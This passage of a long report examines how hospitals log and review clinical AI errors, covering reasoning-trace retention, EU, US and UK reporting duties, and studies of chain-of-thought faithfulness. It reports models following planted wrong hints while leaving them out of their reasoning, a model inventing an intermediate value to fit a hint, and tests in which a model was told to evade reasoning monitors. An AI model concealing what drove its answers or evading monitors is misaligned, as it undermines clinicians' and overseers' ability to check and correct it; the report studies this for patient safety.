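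Sampling works for estimating how often something happens, but not for explaining a particular error, because a 5% random sample has a 95% chance of missing that error's trace. Risk triggers do better if they pick the right cases, but the false history in the example had a confidence score of 0.93, so a trigger for scores below 0.90 would not have saved its trace. Triggers also collect cases that already looked unusual, and Noori and colleagues warn that this can leave out low-risk uses in which slow failures or automation bias might show up.

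### Does the hospital receive the trace?

A hospital that runs an open model on servers it controls can save every word the model writes. The San Diego team could do this because it ran Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in the hospital's own secure cloud and prompted the model to reason step by step.

Most of the best-known models run on their developers' servers, and the developer decides what to send back. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the company did not return the raw reasoning of its reasoning models, but customers could request a summary. Anthropic returned the full reasoning text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models. Google offered summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning to customers who turned the option on. A hospital that used one of these services would therefore usually have received a summary, or no reasoning if its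 software did not request one. A summary is weaker evidence than the full trace because condensing the text can drop or distort a step.

Developers do not keep this material for long either. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. A hospital that finds an error two months later cannot count on the developer to supply the missing trace.

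Many hospitals are a further step removed from the model's developer, because they buy a finished tool from a vendor that pays the developer for the model. Noori and colleagues suggest placing logging software where calls to the model leave the hospital's systems, to record them without changing the model. But if the vendor calls the model from its own servers, the software can't record those calls and the hospital sees only the finished summary. Terms also vary between models, so a hospital should settle in its contract what the vendor will hand over after an error and how long each company will keep it.

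### Should hospitals keep traces?

The main argument for keeping traces is that nobody can recover them later. Running the case again produces a new trace, which may differ from the original even if the answer is the same. Reviewers can also use a trace to find a passage worth checking, even if the trace doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For agents that assess their own work, Dinc and Ardic (2026) argue in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that hospitals should log these assessments, make them open to audit and tie them to update rules set in advance, because an agent that adapts without oversight is harder to reproduce, and it is harder to hold anyone accountable for what it does.

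Storage is a fairly weak objection to keeping reasoning traces, because text takes up little space. If a tool writes 1,000 summaries a week and each trace is 2,000 words (about 12 kilobytes), a year of traces takes up about 0.6 gigabytes. Agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task would need much more. Noori and colleagues expect a full event log to take up gigabytes to terabytes per hospital per day.

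Privacy is a more serious problem. A trace may include parts of a patient's history that the answer rightly leaves out, such as an old HIV test in a case about a sprained ankle. Every saved trace is then another copy of sensitive information that someone could misuse or steal. Vendors also worry that competitors could use large collections of traces to imitate a model or work out the prompts behind a product.

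Noori and colleagues suggest keeping the log separate from the legal medical record. Outputs that influenced care would be stored in the patient's file, and the log would contain only pointers to them. This limits who sees the details, but it could also make it harder for patients to trace an error through their own records, as the man in London did. The researchers also propose that patients be able to download a record of the AI's part in their care, which would help if hospitals adopted it.

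Traces also create legal risk. Suppose a trace lists a clot in the lung as a possibility, the answer leaves it out, and the patient turns out to have one. Her lawyer could argue that the system had identified the danger, even though the doctor never saw the trace. But a hospital that deletes its records may be unable to show what answer the doctor received, which could hurt its defence just as much.

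A reasonable compromise is to save the execution record for every use, keep all traces for a limited period, and then delete the traces that nobody has linked to a reported error. MedLog's design allows this kind of tiered storage. If an error is discovered after that period, its trace will already have been deleted, but nobody has to guess in advance which outputs will turn out to be wrong.

### What the EU will require hospitals to log

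None of the laws, standards or reporting schemes discussed here explicitly requires anyone to keep a reasoning trace. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and systems for triaging emergency patients. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, explains that an AI medical device can fall under both the AI Act and device law. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall under neither.

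The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. RGPD's *Article 12*, a copy of the law on a training company's site, gives the logs' three purposes in full. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring by the provider, which is usually the developer, and support monitoring by the deployer, such as a hospital. The article does not settle whether logs must include a system's reasoning, though a regulator might conclude that a particular system cannot be traced properly without it. The article's only detailed list of what a log must contain is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

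Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a tool runs entirely on the vendor's servers, that duty may fall on the vendor alone, and the hospital would have to ask for the log. Six months may be too short for a false diagnosis that does no visible harm until another doctor relies on it a year later.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not be enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what and from failed oversight. No court has settled this reading of the law, but the London case supports the practical point. A log of what staff opened, edited and saved would probably have shown that the summariser had started a corrected version, which a log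 of Annie's input and output would not have shown.

These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendments, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes difficulties with these rules to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

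The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The new law allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make device law the main framework for these products. A hospital buying a tool now would do better to require logging in the contract than to wait for the law.

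### Who has to report an error

When an error harms a patient, the company that makes the product must usually report it. The table gives the main legal deadlines in the EU and the United States for software that counts as a medical device.

| Who reports | To whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker, under the EU AI Act | National authority | Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 2 if widespread |
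| Device maker, under EU device law | National device authority | Incidents that led, or could have led, to death, a serious decline in health or a serious public health threat | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline; 2 for a public health threat |
| Device maker, in the US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 days; 5 working days in some urgent cases |
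| Hospital, in the US | FDA and the maker for deaths; normally the maker for serious injuries | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to | 10 working days |

The first row is narrow because of an exception for medical devices. Article 73 of the AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident, including a death or serious harm to someone's health. For medical devices, the European Commission's *Article 73* limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights. If a triage tool consistently placed patients from one ethnic group lower in the queue, its maker might have to report this under the AI Act. If the tool missed one patient's heart attack, the maker would report it under device law instead.

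Device law covers near misses that could have led to serious harm. The false diabetes diagnosis might have qualified if Annie counted as a device and the rules applied in London, because a doctor who trusted the record could have prescribed a drug that lowers blood sugar. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether that possibility was serious enough.

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that deploys an AI system and identifies a serious incident must also inform the provider immediately, because the provider may not know about it. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. The Act called for the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission opened its consultation on the draft only on 26 September, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Since finding the cause can take longer than the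 deadline allows, Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Under the same article, a provider investigating an incident must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. Every hospital could usefully adopt this rule. After an alarming error, a developer will want to change the prompt or update the model at once, but if nobody saves the old version first, reviewers cannot rerun the case on the system that failed. Staff can still protect patients by switching the tool off or checking everything it produces, since neither step destroys evidence.

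The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays the chapter sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Article 73, which contains the duty to report, is in a different chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the duty is in force before the rules that decide which systems it covers, so it probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

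### Software that escapes US device reporting

In the United States, some decision-support software is not legally a medical device, so the deadlines in the table do not apply to it. This exemption has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, such as guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions, which rules out software that advises patients directly. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, instead of having to rely mainly on the software.

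A language model that reads typed notes and suggests diagnoses to a doctor could meet the first three conditions, but the fourth is harder to meet. A tool might show the doctor the guideline and the lines of the patient's record that it used, so that she could check them herself. A reasoning trace on its own is a poor substitute, because it may sound convincing without reflecting what produced the answer. Software that only handles administration or records, which may include many scribes, also generally falls outside the definition of a device, so a scribe could write down the wrong drug without anyone having a duty to report it to the FDA as a device problem.

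### Safety standards and voluntary reports in the UK

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each organisation must appoint a clinician to oversee safety, keep a log of hazards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a tool like Annie, both the company and the practice would have these duties. The hazard log should list the ways the tool might harm someone, such as writing a diagnosis that is not in the source letter, and the safeguards against each. It differs from an event log because people write it in advance and update it as they learn of new problems.

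Patients and staff can also report problems with devices, including software and AI, through the Yellow Card scheme run by the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Reporting is voluntary for the public and health workers, while manufacturers have separate legal duties. A patient who finds a false diagnosis in his file could therefore report it, although he might not know that AI was involved or that the software is a medical device.

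### ECRI's network and other voluntary routes

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, has run a free and confidential reporting service for medical devices since 1972. In August 2026, it extended the service to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health workers can now report wrong outputs or unsafe behaviour by any AI tool used in care, including errors caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. The service isn't limited to products that legally count as medical devices, so it can take reports about AI scribes that FDA reporting doesn't cover.

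ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Like the 2024 survey of health professionals, this survey gives no error rate. The number who were unsure may matter more, because a hospital would expect people in these roles to know, and an event log would at least have given them something to check.

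The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially, for example through patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports from many hospitals. US law generally protects reports prepared for these organisations from use in lawsuits. That protection does not normally extend to a patient's original medical record. It may not cover an event log kept for everyday operations either, so a hospital's lawyers may still worry about the log even if staff feel free to be frank in the report.

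*The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025) recommends that hospitals collect near misses themselves. Individual users would learn where a model tends to go wrong, and the hospital could write guidance for everyone on frequent errors. This depends on staff reporting errors they have already fixed, which busy people seldom do unless it takes only a few seconds. A button next to the AI's text could help by attaching the event's identifier automatically. The doctor would then only need to write "It was her mother who had the clot", and reviewers could use the identifier to find the prompt, the model version and any saved trace.

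## Does a reasoning trace show why the AI made the error?

A reasoning trace explains a wrong answer only to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, which is called its faithfulness. This matters because a reviewer who opens the log will probably turn to the trace first, since it looks like an explanation. In experiments on medical exam questions, traces often left out things that had changed the answer, and many of their steps made no measurable difference to it. The experiments have serious limits, but they show that a reviewer can't treat a trace as proof of what caused an error.

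### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the answer came about. Suppose a model suggests pneumonia because an old letter in its prompt contains that diagnosis, but its trace discusses only the patient's fever and cough. The trace may convince a doctor, and every statement in it may be true, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the letter. A trace that read "The old letter lists pneumonia, so the answer is pneumonia" would be faithful but implausible. A doctor would dismiss the reasoning but learn what caused the error.

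Plausibility is easier to judge because the reader needs only the text, but it can mislead. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the orderly style of reasoning models can make hallucinated content look more credible.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions. (Chain of thought is the usual term for the steps a model writes before its answer.) The steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps and not on something hidden, and the trace must include every factor that mattered. The reasoning should also be sound, but the paper relaxes this condition because a model can reason badly. This exception matters for incident review, where the most useful trace would be an accurate record of bad reasoning.

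Few traces will fully meet all these conditions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) therefore treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. A trace that omits a minor influence can still lead a reviewer to the main one.

### The premise that needs testing

In the constructed log entry for Dr A, the assistant attributed a mother's 2019 lung clot to her breathless daughter and suggested a new one. The trace included the sentence "An earlier clot makes a new one more likely". A reviewer might reason as follows:

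1. The trace relies on a false statement, that the patient had an earlier clot.
2. The diagnosis follows from that statement.
3. So the false statement caused the wrong diagnosis.

The reviewer can check the first point against the old letter and the second with any doctor. But the conclusion also assumes that the model used this step to reach the diagnosis. The model may have suggested a clot because of the breathlessness alone. In that case it would have given the same diagnosis with the correct history, and fixing the history would not prevent the next wrong diagnosis.

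A trace can contain a false step that has no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next line and gets the right total. If the total had been wrong for some other reason, a reviewer could easily have blamed the 16.

To find out whether a trace shows why the AI made the error, someone has to change the question, the prompt or the trace itself and see whether the answer changes too, because reading the trace more closely can't settle this.

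### Hiding the evidence behind a step

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. The test used 100 questions drawn at random from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps with its answer and quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then replaced the quoted words in the question with "[REDACTED]", one quote at a time, and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if redacting its quote changed the answer.

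On average, the test classed 10% of ChatGPT's steps as causal, 12% of Claude's and 11% of Gemini's. It can't establish that the other steps, roughly nine in ten, had no effect on the answer.

As Jiang and colleagues point out, redacting one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats something the model can find elsewhere. One of the questions, for example, describes a baby boy with light skin, silver hair and "recurrent bacterial infections", a phrase that one of the model's steps quoted. The researchers redacted the phrase, but the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so the model lost almost no information. If any one of three findings is enough for a diagnosis, hiding them one at a time will not change the answer, even though hiding all three would. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method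 gives a lower bound.

The researchers also altered the question rather than the trace, so they tested whether the evidence cited in a step mattered, which is close to what a reviewer wants to know. They didn't test whether writing the step down had any effect.

Afolabi and colleagues draw a further conclusion that their figures do not support. They report that redaction improved answers more often than it harmed them, and take this as a sign that the steps were unfaithful. For ChatGPT, redaction corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of right ones. But ChatGPT had answered just 8 of the 100 questions wrongly to begin with:

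- Corrected: 31% of 8, or about 2.5 answers
- Spoiled: 5% of 92, or about 4.6 answers

Overall, redaction lowered accuracy slightly, from 92% to 90%. By the same calculation, accuracy also fell for the other two models. The high correction rate may just mean that the models were close to undecided on the questions they got wrong, so a small change could be enough to change the answer.

This could also affect a result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 MedQA questions in which correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. If wrong answers change more easily, they will appear to depend more on whatever the researchers alter, whether or not their traces explain them better. The result would otherwise be encouraging for incident review, which deals mostly with incorrect answers.

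### Wrong hints that the models followed

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". They asked each model for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer, then searched the reasoning for any mention of the hint.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
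|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Accuracy was around 90% without the hint, so the hint was clearly the main cause of the wrong answers. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical arguments for the wrong option, with no detected reference to the hint. When the hint was correct, all three models scored 99% or 100%, and none mentioned it. The search was for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtler references.

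Mentioning the hint did not make Claude more accurate. It chose the hinted answer in 41 of the 51 cases where it mentioned the hint and in 39 of the 49 where it did not, or about 80% of the time in both groups.

A hospital record can contain hints too, though less obvious ones. Suppose a referral letter mistakenly describes a patient as a "known diabetic", and a model repeats the diagnosis. If the trace includes the patient's thirst and tiredness but not the letter, a reviewer may spend hours examining how the model weighs symptoms and never correct the letter.

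These results probably overstate the problem for a full reasoning trace. A rationale of two to four sentences has little room to mention everything, and it is different from the longer working that a reasoning model may produce before it replies. A model trained to follow instructions can also be expected to accept an explicit statement of the correct answer. The experiment is most relevant to tools that display a brief rationale beside each suggestion.

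Not every influence had such an effect. The researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, to test whether this would make them favour B on the next question. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

The study also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians judged qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople judged how clear, useful and trustworthy the answers seemed. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Agreement within each group was only moderate. The study presents the physicians' ratings as an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians could judge only the text, so they could recognise a bad argument but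 couldn't tell whether the model had actually used a good one.

### Edits that the trace did not mention

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of tests in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 generated responses. In the main test, they changed one clinical detail in a question and checked whether the trace mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. The edits altered the patient's age or sex, reversed a statement such as "reports fever", or swapped a word, such as "mild" for "severe".

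For example, one question was which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". In its new trace, the model still discussed "acute mountain sickness", and it chose acetazolamide again.

The results for 10,615 such edits, across the 11 open models in the study, were as follows:

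| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues concentrate on the 72.9% in which neither the trace nor the answer reflected the edit. That figure seems fairly robust. It came from a simple program that searched each trace for the new word, and when a language model judged the traces by meaning instead, the figure was 74.3%.

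The count is harder to interpret. Two clinicians examined 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither found that the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong, so keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Acetazolamide may well be the best of the four listed drugs for chronic mountain sickness too. The complaint is that the edit should have appeared in the trace even if the answer did not need to change.

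But when a trace does not reflect an edit, the model may have ignored the edit, and the trace may be faithful. Llama may have handled the question as if it were still about the acute illness, as its trace suggests. The 72.9% is good evidence that these models overlook clinical details, or at least do not discuss them, but weaker evidence that their traces misrepresent how they reached their answers.

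A reviewer should worry more about the 16.6% of edits that changed the answer but were not mentioned in the trace. Answers changed after 19.5% of all edits (2.9% + 16.6%), and the edit was mentioned in the trace in only about 15% of those cases (2.9 / 19.5). Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the changes, because the researchers had the open models choose the most probable token each time. However, two of the 11 models accounted for nearly half of the 16.6%, and one of these, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of the original questions correctly.

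Xu and colleagues also cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps, changed a number or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original score for 11 of the 14 models. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could solve it again without relying on the trace. For most of these models and questions, then, a damaged step did not determine whether the answer was right. This is the most direct evidence against the reviewer's unstated premise.

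Writing a trace also brought little benefit. Across nine open models, answering directly scored higher than reasoning step by step by a median of 0.4 points. Telling two models to make sure their answers followed from their written steps barely changed the results, so a hospital probably can't solve the problem with a better prompt.

These findings extend only so far because the open models were mostly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while many commercial tools use much larger models. The study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but stored only their answer letters after each edit, so the 72.9% figure does not apply to them. Every question was multiple-choice, so the study did not test writing such as a discharge summary or a consultation note.

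In their title, Xu and colleagues use "decorative" to mean that a trace does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than saying the trace misdescribes what did drive it. A decorative trace can still help a reader check the answer.

### The dispute over traces as explanations

The wider argument dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says this rules out the simple account in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer. Answer position had almost no effect in Afolabi and colleagues' test, which suggests that newer models may be less prone to this bias.

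Anthropic tested reasoning models with hints in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned about 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training the models to make better use of their traces increased faithfulness, but the gains soon levelled off.

Barez and colleagues argue that part of the problem comes from how language models work. A model performs many computations in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text, so the trace can capture only some of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who examined its internal states found that it combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

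In another case, researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal states indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. A reviewer with only the trace would have found the false 0.8 and wrongly blamed an arithmetic slip.

Medical researchers often rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought and judged that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces are faithful, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

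Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with hints confuse incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. With more computation, models mentioned the hint much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. With the mistaken referral letter, for example, the words "known diabetic" might lead the model to write about thirst and tiredness, and those sentences might then lead it to diagnose diabetes.

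This is a good reply to the claim that traces are only decoration, since the sentences about thirst would have helped produce the diagnosis. It is less useful to someone investigating an incident, because the mistake that needs correcting is in the letter, which the trace does not mention. A trace that omits the cause of an error can mislead a reviewer as badly as an unfaithful one.

### When the model needs the written steps

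A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* points out that choosing an option because someone has supplied it takes almost no reasoning, and argues that a model facing a hard problem with many dependent steps would have to write its reasoning down. Barez and colleagues accept that on difficult tasks the trace can be part of the computation that produces the answer. Xu and colleagues' exam questions were evidently not of this kind, because the models did about as well without a trace, so their results may be weak evidence about tasks in which a trace makes a large difference.

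Experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025). METR recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad the model uses for memory and planning, rather than as a story about how it thinks.

A model may need to write out its steps to calculate a drug dose. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and should receive 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 270 mg. The trace gives the weight as 81 kg and the answer is 1,215 mg, which is 81 × 15. It is hard to see how the model would reach 1,215 without using the wrong weight, so the trace is strong evidence of how the error happened. The reviewer would still have to check the prompt, since the model may have swapped the digits or copied a weight that was already wrong. A trace is weaker evidence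 of why a model diagnosed a clot in the lung, because it could have reached that diagnosis in many ways.

A trace can also improve an answer without explaining it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they produced meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of a long trace may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps.

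Newer models will not necessarily have more informative traces. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. However, the findings on evasion in OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

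Jiang and colleagues found no study that tests the faithfulness of free-text reasoning about patient records collected over time, which many hospital tools have to handle. So nobody knows whether a summariser's trace is more or less faithful than the traces in these exam experiments.

### What a reviewer can use a trace for

An unfaithful trace still contains claims that a reviewer can check. In the clot example, one claim is that the woman had a clot in 2019, which the old letter contradicts. Another is that an earlier clot makes a new one more likely, which is true. Checking them takes a few minutes and exposes a false history that someone must correct in the patient's file, whether or not it caused the diagnosis. As Jiang and colleagues note, though, this kind of checking doesn't show why the model produced those claims.

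The trace also gives the reviewer hypotheses she might not otherwise have thought to test. If the false history led to the diagnosis, rerunning the case with the correct history should produce a different answer, or at least a less confident one. If the answer stays the same, the reviewer should look for other causes, though the false history may also have been enough to produce the error on its own.

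A reviewer can't rule out that a document misled the model just because the trace doesn't mention it. ChatGPT and Gemini never mentioned the wrong hints that misled them, so the reviewer has to read everything in the prompt. A single trace is also a weak basis for conclusions about other patients. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that the structure of models' reasoning varied between clinically similar cases.

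Until someone has tested the history in this way, the incident report should list it as a confirmed error in the output but only a possible cause of the wrong diagnosis. If the report treats it as the confirmed cause, the hospital may fix the summarising step, close the case and keep using a model that suggests clots for too many breathless patients.

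## How is an incident reviewed with a reasoning trace?

A trace can suggest why an error happened but can't confirm it, so reviewers have to use it within a wider investigation that also covers the software, the staff and their working conditions. Most of the methods hospitals already use for such investigations also work for AI. Reviewers mainly add a check of each claim in the trace against the model's input, and replay tests, in which they run the logged case again.

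### Root cause analysis and its critics

The traditional way to review an incident is root cause analysis. A team from several professions gathers data about the event, builds a timeline, asks "why" repeatedly to trace the event to its underlying causes, and proposes corrective actions, as Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*.

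In a constructed case, a 46-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. An AI assistant reads his notes, writes "D-dimer negative" and judges a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) unlikely. D-dimer is a substance the body produces as it breaks down clots, and in a patient at low risk, a negative blood test for it usually rules out an embolism. Nobody has done the test, but Dr B agrees with the assistant and sends the man home. Two days later he comes back more breathless, and a scan shows a clot.

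A team asking "why" might reason that Dr B sent him home because she believed the test was negative, that she believed this because the assistant had written it, and that the assistant had written it because the model hallucinated. The team could stop at this root cause without asking why the notes didn't show that the test was missing, or why the false result looked real on Dr B's screen. One of the main criticisms of the method is that it looks for a single cause.

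Another criticism is that reviewers judge with hindsight. They know about the clot, so the missing test looks obvious to them, but Dr B saw one of many patients with chest pain, most of whom have no clot. Critics also say the remedies are weak. Many reviews end with a reminder or extra training, which only works if busy people remember it, whereas a change to the software works even when they forget.

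In 2022 NHS England introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which replaced a system built around root cause analysis of serious incidents. Hospitals now have more freedom to decide which incidents to investigate in depth and how. Reviewers look at how people, tasks, equipment and the organisation affect one another, and involve the patient, family and staff. They aim to learn from the incident, not to assign blame or liability.

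This approach suits AI incidents because a false output usually has to get past several safeguards before it harms anyone. Reviewers can slip back into the older habit when they read a reasoning trace, because it reads as one orderly story that ends in the wrong answer.

### Protect the patient and the evidence

The hospital's first duty is to treat the man and tell him what happened. Staff also correct his record by marking the D-dimer entry as false but leaving it visible. The same fault may put other patients at risk, so until the review is finished, the hospital could switch the assistant off or have doctors check every test result against the laboratory system.

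Someone also has to save the evidence on the same day by exporting the trace and the execution record, including the full prompt and the retrieved documents, and taking a picture of the screen as Dr B saw it. The hospital should ask the vendor in writing to keep the model version available and to suspend any automatic deletion.

### Build a timeline

Reviewers build the timeline from the execution record and the hospital's other systems, preferably before reading the trace, so that the trace doesn't influence which events they look for.

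In this case, a nurse recorded the man's symptoms at 09:12. At 09:40 she took blood for a blood count and for troponin, a test for heart damage. The laboratory has no record of a request for a D-dimer test. At 10:31 the assistant's software collected the notes, the two sets of results and the hospital's guideline on chest pain, and the model produced its answer within a minute. Dr B opened the answer at 10:34 and accepted it 40 seconds later. The man left at 10:52.

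The timeline already rules out a delayed or lost result, because the laboratory never had one. It also raises doubt about whether 40 seconds was long enough for Dr B's check, although it could have been if she had already read the notes herself. The reviewers have to ask her whether she had, ideally before they show her the trace, because seeing it could change what she remembers.

### Check each claim in the trace

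Next, a reviewer splits the trace into separate claims and compares each one with the input the model received, not with the patient's current record.

| Claim in the trace | What the model was given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pain is worse on breathing in | Nurse's note | Supported |
| Pulse and oxygen level are normal | Nurse's note | Supported |
| Troponin is normal | Laboratory result | Supported |
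| D-dimer is negative | No request and no result | Unsupported |
| A low-risk patient with a negative D-dimer does not need a scan | Hospital guideline | Supported, but does not apply |
| A pulmonary embolism is unlikely | Nothing beyond the claims above | Rests on the false result |

The reviewer marks the D-dimer result as the first unsupported claim. The next claim, about low-risk patients, is medically sound, so someone who judged only the quality of the argument might have approved the whole trace.

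The reviewer starts at the first unsupported claim, but the error may have begun earlier, because the model may already have been leaning towards "unlikely" and written a test result that fitted. The reviewer also checks the input for relevant facts that the trace leaves out, such as a recent operation that would have raised the man's risk of a clot, and in this case finds none.

### Compare rival explanations

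The reviewers then list the ways the error could have happened and what they would expect to find in each case.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The model lacked a fact it needed | The notes list only completed tests, so nothing indicated that the D-dimer was missing |
| Bad retrieval | The software fetched an old result, another patient's result or a misleading document | No stray result, but the guideline contains the phrase "if D-dimer negative" |
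| Model error | The model invents a result that its input gives it no reason to report | Possible |
| Interface | The screen made the claim look more reliable than it was | The assistant's text appeared under the heading "Results" |
| Human check | The doctor could have caught the error but did not | Dr B assumed that the nurse had ordered the test, and did not open the laboratory results |

An incident can have several of these causes at once. Missing input, bad retrieval and model error explain why the false text appeared, while the interface and the human check explain why it reached the patient. A model that invents a result missing from the notes has made an error, but the hospital can still prevent such errors by making the notes more complete.

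### Run replay tests

The reviewers rerun the case to choose between the explanations for the false text. They use a copy of the system that can't write to live patient records, with the same model version, prompt, documents and settings. They decide in advance how many runs to do and what counts as a repeat of the error. The person who scores the outputs doesn't know which test each one came from.

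They first run the case 20 times unchanged, and the false D-dimer result appears in 7 runs (35%). The runs differ because the software picks among likely tokens partly at random. A single replay would have had about a 65% chance of not reproducing the error, and a reviewer might then have dismissed the original as a fluke. With only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

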